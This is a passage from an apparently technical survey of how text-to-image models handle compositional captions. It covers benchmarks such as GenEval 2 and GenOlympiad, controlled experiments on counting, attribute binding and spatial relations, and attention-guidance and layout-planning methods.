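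*EPIC*'s figures come from Soft-TIFA, an automatic judge that Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2. Soft-TIFA uses templates to generate one question for each part of the caption, so that no part is left out, and records the probability that a question-answering model assigns to the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of parts that are correct. The geometric mean, which drops sharply if any probability is low, estimates whether the whole picture is correct.

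On this benchmark, Soft-TIFA ranks a correct picture above a wrong one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. But it overestimates how many pictures are fully correct. It gave Nano Banana 44.6% without rewriting, while people gave it 31.0%. Soft-TIFA takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that each part is correct, so one wrong part can lower the score too little. If nine parts have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.1, the picture is almost certainly wrong, but the geometric mean is still 0.76. FLUX.2-dev's overall score of 42.1% by this measure therefore probably overstates how often its pictures are entirely right.

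### GenOlympiad: drawing the evidence on the picture

Vision-language models count badly, so asking one whether there are 23 dice in a picture is not a good test of whether there are. GenOlympiad, published in October 2026, breaks the question into steps that the judge can handle. One of its tasks asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. That is close to the maximum of 138, so nearly every die has to show a five or a six. The check runs as follows:

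1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero.
2. The program draws a box around each die. The judge checks whether the boxes fit, and the program redraws them until they do or the attempts run out.
3. For each box, the program records the position, the size and the number on the die.
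4. An ordinary program counts the dice, adds up the numbers and compares the results with 23 and 131.

The strict score gives credit only if the image meets every hard requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. Other tasks use different evidence. For example, to check whether a compass needle points at the setting sun, the program extends the needle with a line and tests whether the line crosses the sun's outline.

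Hu and colleagues compared the judge with people on 117 hard questions that need such evidence. Its answers matched theirs 68.4% of the time when it was asked directly and 91.5% with the evidence drawn in. Over all 365 questions in their study, agreement was 95.3%. Most of the disagreements were pictures that people passed and the judge failed, so the scores may be slightly too low. To reach this accuracy, the judge has to examine each picture almost 60 times on average.

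If the program cannot place its boxes or lines, it drops the task instead of counting it as a failure. Weaker models have more tasks dropped, and the share of dropped tasks has a rank correlation of −0.92 with the strict score. Some of those pictures were presumably too poor to check, so the benchmark probably scores weak models slightly too high.

### What the 801 prompts test

The benchmark has 801 prompts, which average about 200 words and two hard requirements each. Hu and colleagues wrote example tasks by hand, and Claude Opus 5 proposed about 1,600 tasks based on them. The researchers then tried these tasks on five image models and discarded any that were too easy. Because of this filtering, the scores show how models do at the edge of their ability and are a poor guide to how they handle ordinary requests. The filtering also lowers the scores of the five models used for it, which include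 GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 but not GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana Pro. The handwritten examples came from failures of GPT-Image-2 in particular.

The prompts test nine abilities, four of them mainly about composition. Quantity and precision covers large numbers of objects and exact ratios and angles. Spatial and 3D reasoning covers positions, perspective and the unfolding of solid shapes. Long-range consistency requires, for example, that a comic character wear the same hat and rings in every panel, which is attribute binding across panels. Counterfactual instruction following covers scenes that go against what usually happens, such as a football team celebrating because it lost. These prompts resemble the reversed captions that DALL-E 3 had trouble with.

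The other five abilities depend more on calculation or knowledge. Latent computation requires the model to work out a result that the prompt doesn't state. World knowledge covers flags and time differences between countries, and symbolic systems covers circuits, sheet music and molecules written in chemical notation. Physical consistency involves facts such as where jets of water from different heights land. Text fidelity tests writing and language, for instance by asking for twelve lines that all end in "-ation". The boundaries between abilities are loose, since a prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131 tests both counting and arithmetic.

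In this table, the composition column averages the strict scores for the four abilities closest to composition.

| System | Strict, overall | Relaxed, overall | Composition | Latent computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 56.1 | 34.0 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 37.5 | 52.4 | 30.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 | 24.3 | 55.8 |
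| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 38.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 16.1 | 6.5 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 11.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 14.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Nano Banana Pro leads GPT-Image-2.5 by 9 points overall but only 4 on composition. Its biggest lead is almost 32 points, on latent computation. GPT-Image-2.5 is ahead on spatial and 3D reasoning, at 18.4 against 11.2. However, differences of a few points on a single ability mean little. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, its overall score fell only from 14.9 to 14.2, but its score on symbolic systems fell from 20.5 to 13.5.

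Prompt rewriting shows that much of the difficulty lies in working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, the same image model's overall score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, and its score on latent computation rose from 6.5 to 55.8. The language model can work out the answer first, so the image model only has to draw it. Composition improved less, from 16.1 to 24.3, and spatial reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A different rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the overall score practically unchanged at 15.1. The benefit evidently comes from the language model's reasoning, since extra words alone do little.

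Language models that write code to draw the picture, rather than generating the pixels themselves, have the highest scores. GPT-6 Astra, which did this with a program in a web page, scored 40.5. A program can repeat a shape exactly 35 times or place it at exact coordinates, which makes number and position much easier to get right. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8 on quantity and precision, against 17.1 for Nano Banana Pro. It also had internet access, which helps with questions of fact. Its pictures were less attractive, scoring 4.6 out of 10 for aesthetics against 5.5 for GPT-Image-2.5, and GPT-6 Astra still failed three in five tasks by the strict measure.

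Human voters rank the same models differently. On Image Arena, where people choose between two images, GPT-Image-2 launched with a 242-point lead over Nano Banana 2, the largest in the leaderboard's history, according to The Next Web. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 80% of comparisons. On GenOlympiad, GPT-Image-2 is 2 points behind Nano Banana 2. Arena and GenOlympiad scores generally rise together across models, but a model can win votes for attractive images and everyday requests without being better at hard constraints.

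OpenAI's scores on GenOlympiad have risen with each release tested, from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. GPT-Image-2.6 came out after the benchmark, and no comparable score for it seems to be public.

### The five demands in 2026

Current models meet most of the demands of captions with one or two objects. People accepted 96.7% of Nano Banana's pictures on GenEval, so even if all the failures had fallen in one task, its success rate on that task would still have been about 80%. The tasks include counting up to four and placing one object to the left of another, which most models failed at in 2023.

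Longer captions show larger differences between the demands. *EPIC* gives FLUX.2-dev's results on GenEval 2 for each kind of part:

| Demand | Correct | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 96% | Reliable |
| Attribute binding | 95% | Reliable in short captions |
| Number, two to seven | 66% | Unreliable |
| Spatial relation | 74% | Unreliable |
| Role, tested through verbs | 51% | Unreliable, and hard to measure |

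These results cover one open model and come from an automatic judge, but human judgements agree with the overall pattern. Human judges found that Qwen-Image drew 99% of the requested objects and got 60% of relative positions right. The 95% for attributes needs some caution, because Kamath and colleagues found that many of the remaining attribute errors occur when several objects have different attributes, which is where binding matters. A model that gets each attribute right 95% of the time would get all six attributes in a caption right only 74% of the time.

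The figure for verbs may be too low, because Soft-TIFA judges actions more strictly than people do. Automatic checkers in general have trouble with actions. In an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, *EPIC*'s checker recognised only 37% of the actions and roles that the pictures showed correctly. A verb score also combines whether the picture shows a chase with whether the right animal is doing the chasing. Reversed captions judged by people, like those that Fu and colleagues used for DALL-E 3, would separate the two.

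Captions can also specify what to leave out, which short captions about cubes don't do. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests this with prompts that contain negation, and people accepted only 34.3% of 600 pictures. The fault that led DALL-E 2 to put umbrellas in half of its rainy paintings has therefore not been easy to fix.

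## What decides whether a new combination is drawn correctly

Benchmarks show which captions models get wrong, but not why. DALL-E 3 drew a tiger chasing a rabbit better than a rabbit chasing a tiger, which has at least three possible explanations. Its training data may contain too few images of rabbits chasing other animals, its text encoder may give the two captions similar vectors, or its generator may receive the right information and fail to use it.

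Testing web-trained models can't show what decides whether a new combination is drawn correctly. These models can draw a convincing cat eating sushi with chopsticks, but as Bradley notes in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), their training data may have included such a picture. Failures are just as hard to interpret, since the model may never have learned one of the parts properly. With small models and synthetic scenes, researchers can choose which combinations to leave out of training, check that the model has learned the parts, and change one component at a time.

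### How often a concept occurs on the web

Counting single concepts is feasible even in web data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test sets. For each one, they counted the training examples whose caption contains the word and whose image shows the thing, according to a tagging model. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the frequency $f$:

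$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same amount, $b$, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million. Most concepts are rare in web data, and models learn them poorly.

For CLIP, the trend remained after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the tests, so near copies don't explain it. The evidence on image generation is weaker because the main measure is an aesthetic score, which doesn't show whether the requested object is in the picture. CLIP scores and human ratings gave similar trends, though. The counts also reveal little about pairings, since a search for captions that contain both "teapot" and "whale" can't show how often the teapot is on the whale.

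Jeong and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-2B, a public collection that many diffusion models train on, and used a language model to discard false matches. "In front of" appeared more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of". They also found that Stable Diffusion 3 was better at drawing the right number of objects when captions mention that number more often. That doesn't prove that frequency is the cause, because captions mention large numbers less often and large groups are harder to draw anyway.

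### Colours, numbers and directions

To separate frequency from difficulty, Jeong and colleagues trained their own diffusion models, with about 90 million parameters, on MOSAIC, their set of rendered scenes that differ only in the objects' colours, number or direction. Each of these properties has ten possible values. The directions are sectors 18° wide, with gaps of 18° between them. The models received each value as a code instead of a sentence, so no weakness in a text encoder could affect the results. Classifiers that were almost perfect on real scenes checked 50 pictures for every request.

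The team began without holding out any combinations. Accuracy on colours and directions was above 90% with anything from 2,000 to 100,000 training images, even when the most common value was 7.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Counting accuracy, however, depended on the number of images. With 2,000 it was nearly perfect, because the model had memorised them. With 10,000 there were too many to memorise but too few to learn from. Accuracy peaked early and then fell as the model drew fewer objects, although the pictures stayed sharp and the training loss kept falling. Even at its best point, this model drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time. With 100,000 images counting accuracy recovered, whether or not the data were skewed.

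In these experiments, the amount of data mattered more than its balance. But the gap between "in front of" and "left of" in LAION-2B is larger than the ratio of 7.5 used here, so imbalance may do more harm in web data. With 10,000 images, adding more objects to the scene lowered accuracy on colours and directions too. Giving objects fixed places raised counting accuracy from 70.0% to 99.2% in a version with cars on textured backgrounds.

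Jeong and colleagues then added colour to the counting and direction scenes, so that each task had 100 combinations, such as "three blue spheres". They held out 10, 30, 50 or 80 of these from training and kept the total number of training images about the same. Every colour, number and direction still appeared equally often. But with 80 combinations held out, the training images paired each sphere colour with only two cube colours, which is little evidence that the two vary independently.

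Accuracy on the missing combinations fell in all three tasks as the team removed more of them from the training data. The drop was smallest for colours, larger for counting and largest for directions. Directions had been easier than counting when nothing was held out, so a concept that is easy to learn can still be hard to recombine. With half the combinations missing, purple tended to come out red or blue, and counts were usually off by one, but wrong directions were scattered around the circle. More training images raised accuracy but didn't prevent the decline, and longer training didn't help.

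The same decline appeared with pairs of everyday objects such as couches, bicycles and laptops. When a pair was missing from the training data, the model often drew only one object or got the second one wrong.

They also trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on about 1,500 captioned images from SPEC, a benchmark with realistic scenes. The training loss fell for both positions and counts, but across several training settings, accuracy rose on positions and fell on counts. This supports their finding that counting is fragile. The experiment doesn't test new combinations, because they used GenEval's detector to score images made from the same captions the model had trained on.

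### Which missing examples matter

Which combinations appear in the training data may matter more than what share of them appear. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on pictures of two icons, one above the other, with captions such as "a cup is on top of a key". They used between 30 and 90 icons and tested the models on every arrangement that was missing from training.

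They describe a dataset by two measures. Completeness is the share of icons that appear at least once in a given position, averaged over the positions. Balance measures how evenly each icon is divided between positions. If an icon is on top with probability $q$, its balance is

$$\frac{-q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)}{\ln 2},$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0.47 for an icon that is on top nine times out of ten.

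Accuracy never reached 100% when some icons never appeared in one of the positions, and it stayed below 50% when there were also few icons. Accuracy also suffered when icons appeared more often in one position than the other, though less so when there were more icons. Chang and colleagues separately varied whether each icon's name came first or second in the caption. When some names never appeared in one of those places, the main effect was to delay learning. The share of all possible arrangements included in the training data predicted success poorly. One dataset included only a small share but showed every icon equally often in both positions, and training on it led to perfect accuracy on the missing arrangements.

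By this account, DALL-E 3 would need more training pictures of rabbits chasing things, though not necessarily of rabbits chasing tigers. Chang and colleagues also improved results on natural images by changing the distribution of the training data without adding more data.

Their result seems to conflict with that of Jeong and colleagues, whose models got worse even though every colour appeared equally often on both shapes. The number of different combinations probably explains the discrepancy. Thirty icons can form $30 \times 29 = 870$ ordered pairs, so even a small share includes many pairs, while 20% of Jeong and colleagues' 100 combinations is only 20. Chang and colleagues also found that more icons helped in every condition.

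### Skills that have to come together

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) followed a diffusion model as it learned to combine shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training data contained large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. A small blue triangle therefore differed from every training figure in at least two properties.

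The model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but drew most things red until about the tenth. By the twentieth it could draw blue figures that differed from the nearest training example in one property. Around the fortieth it suddenly learned to draw small blue triangles. Colour had caused the delay, because a figure is correct only if its shape, size and colour are all correct.

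Okawa and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a network needs $n$ skills and has a probability $p$ of learning each one at every step. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n.$$

For $p = 0.05$, this reaches 90% after 45 steps with one skill, 66 with three, and 89 with ten. Ten skills take only about twice as long as one, and they seem to appear all at once. Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, since the average of the three properties' accuracies rises much more smoothly than their product.

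The formula overestimates the benefit of longer training, because it assumes that the network eventually learns every skill and never loses one. The models that Jeong and colleagues trained lost the ability to count, and their accuracy on unseen combinations levelled off. Jeong and colleagues point out that earlier experiments, including this one, used continuous values for properties such as colour, which cover the possible combinations much more densely than ten fixed values do.

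The number of examples needed also depended on the skill. About ten images of large blue circles were enough for the model to start changing colours, while shape required more images and had a clearer threshold. The model needed more examples to draw an unseen combination than to draw the kind of figure shown in the examples. Later training did little to correct the effects of bad data. One model had come to associate small size with triangles and drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Training it further on one of the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes made it forget combinations it could already draw.

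### Abilities that a prompt doesn't bring out

A model that draws a combination wrong may still be able to draw it correctly. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. The team also tried asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data, and changing the network's internal vectors directly. Each method worked in all five runs after about 6,000 steps.

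Ordinary requests failed mostly because of the module that processes them. When Park and colleagues put the fully trained version of that module into an earlier version of the model, ordinary requests started working at about the same point in training as exaggerated ones. With photographs of faces, ordinary requests for women in hats still failed after 2 million training steps, although changing the internal vectors produced such images. This may be why Neyshabur got Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by rewording the prompt.

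Incomplete training captions can lead a model to draw the wrong color. People seldom write "red strawberry", so a model may learn red as part of the meaning of "strawberry" and draw a red one even when the caption says yellow. Park and colleagues reproduced this by deleting the word "red" from a growing share of the training captions for red triangles. As the share grew, the model's drawings of a "blue triangle" changed from blue to purple to red. With "red" deleted from half of the captions, exaggerated requests still worked after about 1,000 training steps, but ordinary ones failed in three of five runs even after 2,000.

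*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* reports a similar effect when one label in ten was missing at random. These experiments suggest that DALL-E 3's recaptioning helps the model separate an object from its usual colour, because the new captions mention that colour even when it is ordinary. CLIP scores would hardly show this benefit.

### Each condition in its own place

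Bradley asks what structure would allow a diffusion model to combine conditions it has never seen together. The theory uses the score, which gives the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. A diffusion model's noise estimate is the score with its sign reversed and a scaling factor. For pixel $i$ and noise level $t$, Bradley calls the score local if

$$s^t[x \mid c](i) = \nabla \log p^t\big[x_{N_i} \mid c_{L_i}\big](i),$$

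where $N_i$ is a limited set of pixels and $L_i$ a limited set of conditions. To decide how to change the pixel, the model needs to know only those pixels and those conditions.

Bradley's definition of composition divides the picture into separate regions $M_j$, one for each condition $c_j$:

$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_k) = p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid \emptyset) \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{M_j} \mid c_j)$$

Here $x_{\text{rest}}$ is everything outside the regions, and $\emptyset$ means no condition applies. Bradley proves that a distribution has this form exactly when its score is local, with each pixel depending only on its own region and that region's condition.

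Take a picture with a red cube in region A on the left ($c_1$) and a blue sphere in region B on the right ($c_2$). The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln p(x \mid c_1, c_2) = \ln p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid \emptyset) + \ln p(x_A \mid c_1) + \ln p(x_B \mid c_2)$$

Only the middle term changes with a pixel in A, so that pixel's score doesn't depend on the sphere. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so this separation holds at every noise level. A model can therefore learn the left side from pictures with a red cube on the left, and the right side from pictures with a blue sphere on the right, without ever seeing the two together. If each side can hold ten different things, 20 local rules are enough for all 100 combinations.

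Bradley tested whether a network learns such rules by training models on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects, giving them the objects' locations, and then asking for scenes with more objects. The table shows the largest number of objects at which each model succeeded at least sometimes, provided it also did so at every smaller number.

| How the model received the locations | Ordinary network | Network forced to be local |
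|---|---|---|
| Map marking every object | 7 | Not tested |
| Map marking one object at random | 2 | 9 |
| List of coordinates | 3 | 9 |

While the noise was high, each part of the picture responded mainly to nearby locations in the successful ordinary network, but not in the two that failed. The right-hand column is stronger evidence, because Bradley changed the network but kept the same training images and type of location input. However, "succeeding at least sometimes" is a lenient standard.

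Few captions fit the theory this well. In "a tiger chasing a rabbit", the verb affects both animals' poses and positions, and a style such as watercolour affects every pixel. Bradley gave the open model SDXL a caption that placed a horse between a dog and a cat. Each word influenced all parts of the image almost equally, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right places.

Bradley suggests that in such cases the separation may exist in the network's internal features instead of its pixels. The evidence for this is weak. SDXL's features for two animals, or two art styles, were 1.4 to 1.6 times as similar as those for concepts of different kinds, but in pixel space the ratio was already 1.42. A smaller model trained on a known set of Flickr images drew a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that was not in its data.

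### Twelve desks or twenty-five

Asking for large numbers of objects is another way to find out where information gets lost. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave five open models the same starting noise and changed only the number in the caption. People who didn't know what the captions had asked for counted the objects in 3,088 pictures.

A model can miss the exact number and still draw more objects when asked for more. Yue and Vance therefore took pairs of pictures made from the same noise. If $n(c)$ is the number of objects drawn when the caption asks for $c$, their measure for two requests $c < c'$ is

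$$\Pr\big[\,n(c') > n(c) \;\big|\; n(c') \neq n(c)\,\big].$$

A value of 50% means that the number word has no consistent effect. For comparison, they simulated an estimator that follows the number loosely.

| Model | Larger request gives more, 2–8 | Larger request gives more, 12–25 | Exactly right, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
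| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| Simulated loose estimator | 85–92% | 72–80% | 5–7% |

All five models follow the caption when it asks for a small number of objects. Above ten, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev soon stop following the requested number, while FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image still follow it loosely up to 25. These results come from 16 kinds of object, so small differences between models mean little.

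In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" in the caption leaves the layout mostly intact. The number of objects drawn typically changes by a factor of about 1.5, but it falls nearly as often as it rises. Completely new starting noise changes the number by a factor of about 1.7. When Yue and Vance replaced only the fine detail of the noise, the layout was preserved just as well, but the number still changed by a factor of about 1.35. The coarse part of the noise thus determines the layout of the picture, but not how many objects it contains.

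The text encoder preserves the number. A simple regression on the caption's CLIP vector put large number words it hadn't been trained on in the right order 89% of the time. The generator can also draw large groups. When Yue and Vance started it from a noisy grid with the right number of copies of the object, people counted the requested number in 59% of the pictures, compared with 4% when only the caption gave the number. But this model lacks a reliable connection between the word and the amount. Further training on 1,653 of its own pictures, with captions corrected to the true counts, didn't create one. By people's counts, it worked no better than training with the counts shuffled.

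### Data, encoder or generator

Missing training data is the best-supported cause of failure on new combinations. When Jeong and colleagues changed only which combinations were present, keeping the network and the amount of data fixed, accuracy fell. But how much a model can do with a given set of examples also depends on its design. Bradley's local networks drew nine objects, while ordinary networks trained on the same pictures drew only two or three.

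The text encoder probably matters less in these small models than in DALL-E 2. Jeong and colleagues replaced their encoder with a frozen one trained to keep the values apart, and accuracy on unseen combinations barely improved. In a newer type of network, this encoder and CLIP's text encoder both helped somewhat more, but accuracy still fell as the team removed combinations. However, their captions always named the objects in the same order, so the tests could not expose CLIP's difficulty with swapped attributes or rule out the text encoder as a cause of errors on reversed captions.

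The generator's training objective also matters. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* compares a diffusion model with MaskGIT, which predicts hidden image tokens from a fixed vocabulary, by swapping their components one at a time. Neither the type of tokeniser nor hiding parts of the image during training made a lasting difference. Training the network to predict continuous values instead of tokens gave the largest gain. Models that predicted tokens did worse on new combinations even when they generated the tokens in order, as DALL-E did.

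The reason for this effect is still speculative, and the effect may not matter much in large models. Infinity-8B predicts discrete bits, yet it beat four diffusion models on tests of composition. Those tests don't establish which combinations were new to Infinity-8B, so its result doesn't directly contradict the effect.

*Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) shows that a token-based generator can compose new scenes when its input already separates the objects. Singh, Deng and Ahn's model, SLATE, uses no captions. It learns to summarise an image in a few vectors called slots, and attention leads each slot to cover mostly one object or part of the background. A Transformer then predicts the image's tokens from the slots, much as DALL-E predicts them from words. To compose a new scene, the researchers sorted slots from many images into groups of similar ones, such as hair or faces, and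 picked one slot from each group.

SLATE was trained on CLEVR scenes with three to six objects but could draw scenes with one, two, seven or eight. After training only on single towers of blocks, it could draw two side by side. Its FID on these two-tower scenes was 82, better than the 173 of an earlier slot model that drew each object separately and blended the results. FID doesn't measure whether a picture has the right content, so the sample pictures are the main evidence that the arrangements are correct.

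The task is also easier than following a caption, because a slot taken from a picture of a red cube already combines the cube's colour, shape and position. A text-to-image model has to infer from the words which colour, shape and position belong to the same object.

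## Methods that make images follow complex captions

Retraining a large model on better data is expensive, so researchers look for cheaper ways to make existing models follow captions. They can steer the model while it generates the picture, prepare the caption beforehand, train the finished model a little further, or check and correct each picture.

### Steering attention during generation

In cross-attention, each caption token receives a weight from every position in the image. A token's weights form an attention map, which shows roughly where the model is drawing that word. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) used these maps to study two common faults of Stable Diffusion.

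One fault is that an object in the caption gets no region of the image. Given "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the model might draw the bowl and leave out the cat. This can happen because the design makes every image position attend to something but doesn't ensure that every word receives attention. The other fault is attribute leakage, as when a bench turns yellow because something else in the caption is yellow.

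Attend-and-Excite targets missing objects. During the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the program takes the attention map $A_s$ of each object word $s$, blurs it slightly and computes

$$L = \max_s \big(1 - \max_p A_s[p]\big),$$

where $p$ runs over the positions. Suppose the highest value is 0.7 in the map for "cube" and 0.2 in the map for "sphere". The two losses are 0.3 and 0.8, so $L = 0.8$ and the program works on the sphere. It nudges the noisy image $z_t$ in the direction that lowers the loss, $z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla L$, and leaves the network's parameters alone. Without the blur, the program could raise the attention at a single position while the model drew only something like a body part.

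In a study with 65 people, Attend-and-Excite won 77–91% of the votes against plain Stable Diffusion and two other methods. Colours improved too, although the loss covers only objects. Chefer and colleagues explain that the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the vector for "cat", so a cat that does appear is more likely to be blue. The study's captions were simple pairs, and the method does not help with relations such as "riding on".

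Sueyoshi and Matsubara (2023), in *Predicated Diffusion*, found a more general way to write such losses. They treat each attention value as a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which lets them turn a logical statement into a loss. "The dog is black" means that every position showing the dog is also black:

$$L = -\sum_i \ln\big(1 - A_{\text{dog}}[i]\,(1 - A_{\text{black}}[i])\big)$$

At a position where $A_{\text{dog}}$ is 0.5, raising $A_{\text{black}}$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.29. Further losses penalise a white dog and a black cat. The method fails for "a black dog and a white dog", because it would require every dog to be both colours. It can't enforce a count either, since one dog is enough to make "there is a dog" true.

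### Adding grammar and timing

To use losses like these, a program has to identify which noun each adjective describes. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a full grammatical analysis of the caption, which Marcus had criticised image models for lacking. It uses combinatory categorial grammar, which gives each word a category that specifies what it combines with. "Blue" has the category N/N, meaning that it takes a noun on its right and forms a longer noun, so in "a blue banana and a green vase" it goes with "banana".

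The program uses the analysis in two ways. It puts "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase." in front of the original caption, and it adds a loss that keeps the attention for each object in its half of the picture. Captions that state a position get a different loss. For "a chicken on the right of a suitcase", let $d$ be how much further right the centre of the chicken's attention map lies, and $e$ the vertical distance between the two centres, both as fractions of the image size. The main part of the loss is

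$$[0.25 - d]_+ + [\,|e| - |d|\,]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with 0. Without guidance, the image model Sana put the chicken on top of the suitcase. If the chicken is directly above and 0.4 away, the loss is $0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65$. It reaches zero once the chicken is at least a quarter of the image further right and the two are further apart horizontally than vertically. For numbers, another loss pulls a noun's attention towards the requested number of separate peaks.

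Yamaki and colleagues tested this on T2I-CompBench++ with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a CLIP text encoder, and with a small version of Sana, which uses the language model Gemma 2. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Captions about | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With CCG Diffusion | Sana | With CCG Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.379 | 0.742 | 0.680 | 0.807 |
| Left, right, above, below | 0.115 | 0.305 | 0.314 | 0.453 |
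| Numbers | 0.446 | 0.537 | 0.608 | 0.630 |

They also removed one component at a time. On Sana, removing the added sentences lowered the colour score by 0.065, while removing the left-right loss made no significant difference. On Stable Diffusion, removing the loss lowered the score by 0.030, slightly more than the 0.021 drop from removing the sentences. This fits CLIP's weakness with word order and with left and right.

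Removing the position loss lowered the score by 0.177 on Stable Diffusion and 0.122 on Sana. The number loss added only 0.013 on Stable Diffusion and made no significant difference on Sana, so splitting a noun's attention into three peaks evidently doesn't guarantee three objects.

The method makes generation take 2.2 to 2.4 times as long, mostly because of the gradients. The added sentences also place two objects side by side even if the caption doesn't specify their positions, which a user may not want. For captions about depth and actions, the method did not improve on Predicated Diffusion, which it builds on.

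A program can also use grammar to resolve an ambiguous caption. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child may have the telescope. If the user specifies that the girl has it, the program changes the grammatical category of "with" and rewrites the caption as "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at." GPT-6 Astra judged that 82.7% of the pictures generated with Sana matched the intended reading, compared with 64.1% for the ambiguous caption. Removing the rewriting lowered the share of matching pictures by 18 points, while removing the attention loss had no significant effect.

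Chen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026), in *CoBind*, propose applying different losses at different times. A diffusion model settles the layout early and the fine details late. CoBind therefore guides positions for roughly the first 30% of the process and attributes until about 70%, then lets the model finish undisturbed. It also eases off once the attention maps meet a requirement. For attributes, let $s(a, e)$ be the share of attribute $a$'s attention that falls in the region of object $e$. The loss for an attribute that belongs to $e_i$ is

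$$L = -\ln \frac{\exp(s(a, e_i)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s(a, e_k)/\tau)},$$

which is low only if the attention for "red" covers the cube and avoids the sphere.

The idea is plausible but has no usable evidence yet. Chen and colleagues write that the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed", although their paper already contains full tables of results and ablations. One table gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 an unaided GenEval score of 0.613, far above the 0.42 that *SANA 1.5* reports.

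### Planning the picture first

The simplest preparation is to rewrite the caption before generating the image, which DALL-E 3 already relied on. Rewriting can also hurt results. In GenOlympiad, GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites lowered GPT-Image-2.5's score on spatial reasoning. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes a way to train rewriters on the images their prompts produce rather than on the prompts' wording. The system generates an image from a rewritten prompt, finds an error in the image, revises the prompt and generates a second image. A judge model then checks that the error is gone, that the new image still fits the original request and that it has no new errors. The revised prompt becomes a training example only if it passes all three checks, and it is paired with the earlier prompt as the worse alternative.

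A layout plan is a more explicit kind of preparation, in which a language model decides where everything goes before the drawing starts. In *Think, Plan, Paint*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ATLAS, which does this within a single model. One of their captions describes four balloons, two of which are red and not next to each other. If the balloons hang in a row, only three of the six ways to choose the two red ones keep them apart, so a model that got the number and colours right but ignored the last condition would fail half the time.

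ATLAS handles such a caption in three stages:

1. It writes out its reasoning. There are four balloons, two are red, the others need different colours, and at least one of those must hang between the red ones.
2. It lists the objects with a box for each, using special tokens for the coordinates, which run from 0 to 999.
3. It generates the picture by diffusion, attending to the caption, the reasoning and the boxes.

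A suitable plan would be:

| Object | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red balloon | 50 | 300 | 230 | 600 |
| Blue balloon | 290 | 300 | 470 | 600 |
| Red balloon | 530 | 300 | 710 | 600 |
| Yellow balloon | 770 | 300 | 950 | 600 |

A simple program could check this plan before the image is drawn. The drawing stage then only has to put one balloon of a given colour in each box. This should help with counting, since Yue and Vance's model also counted far better when it started from a noisy grid of objects.

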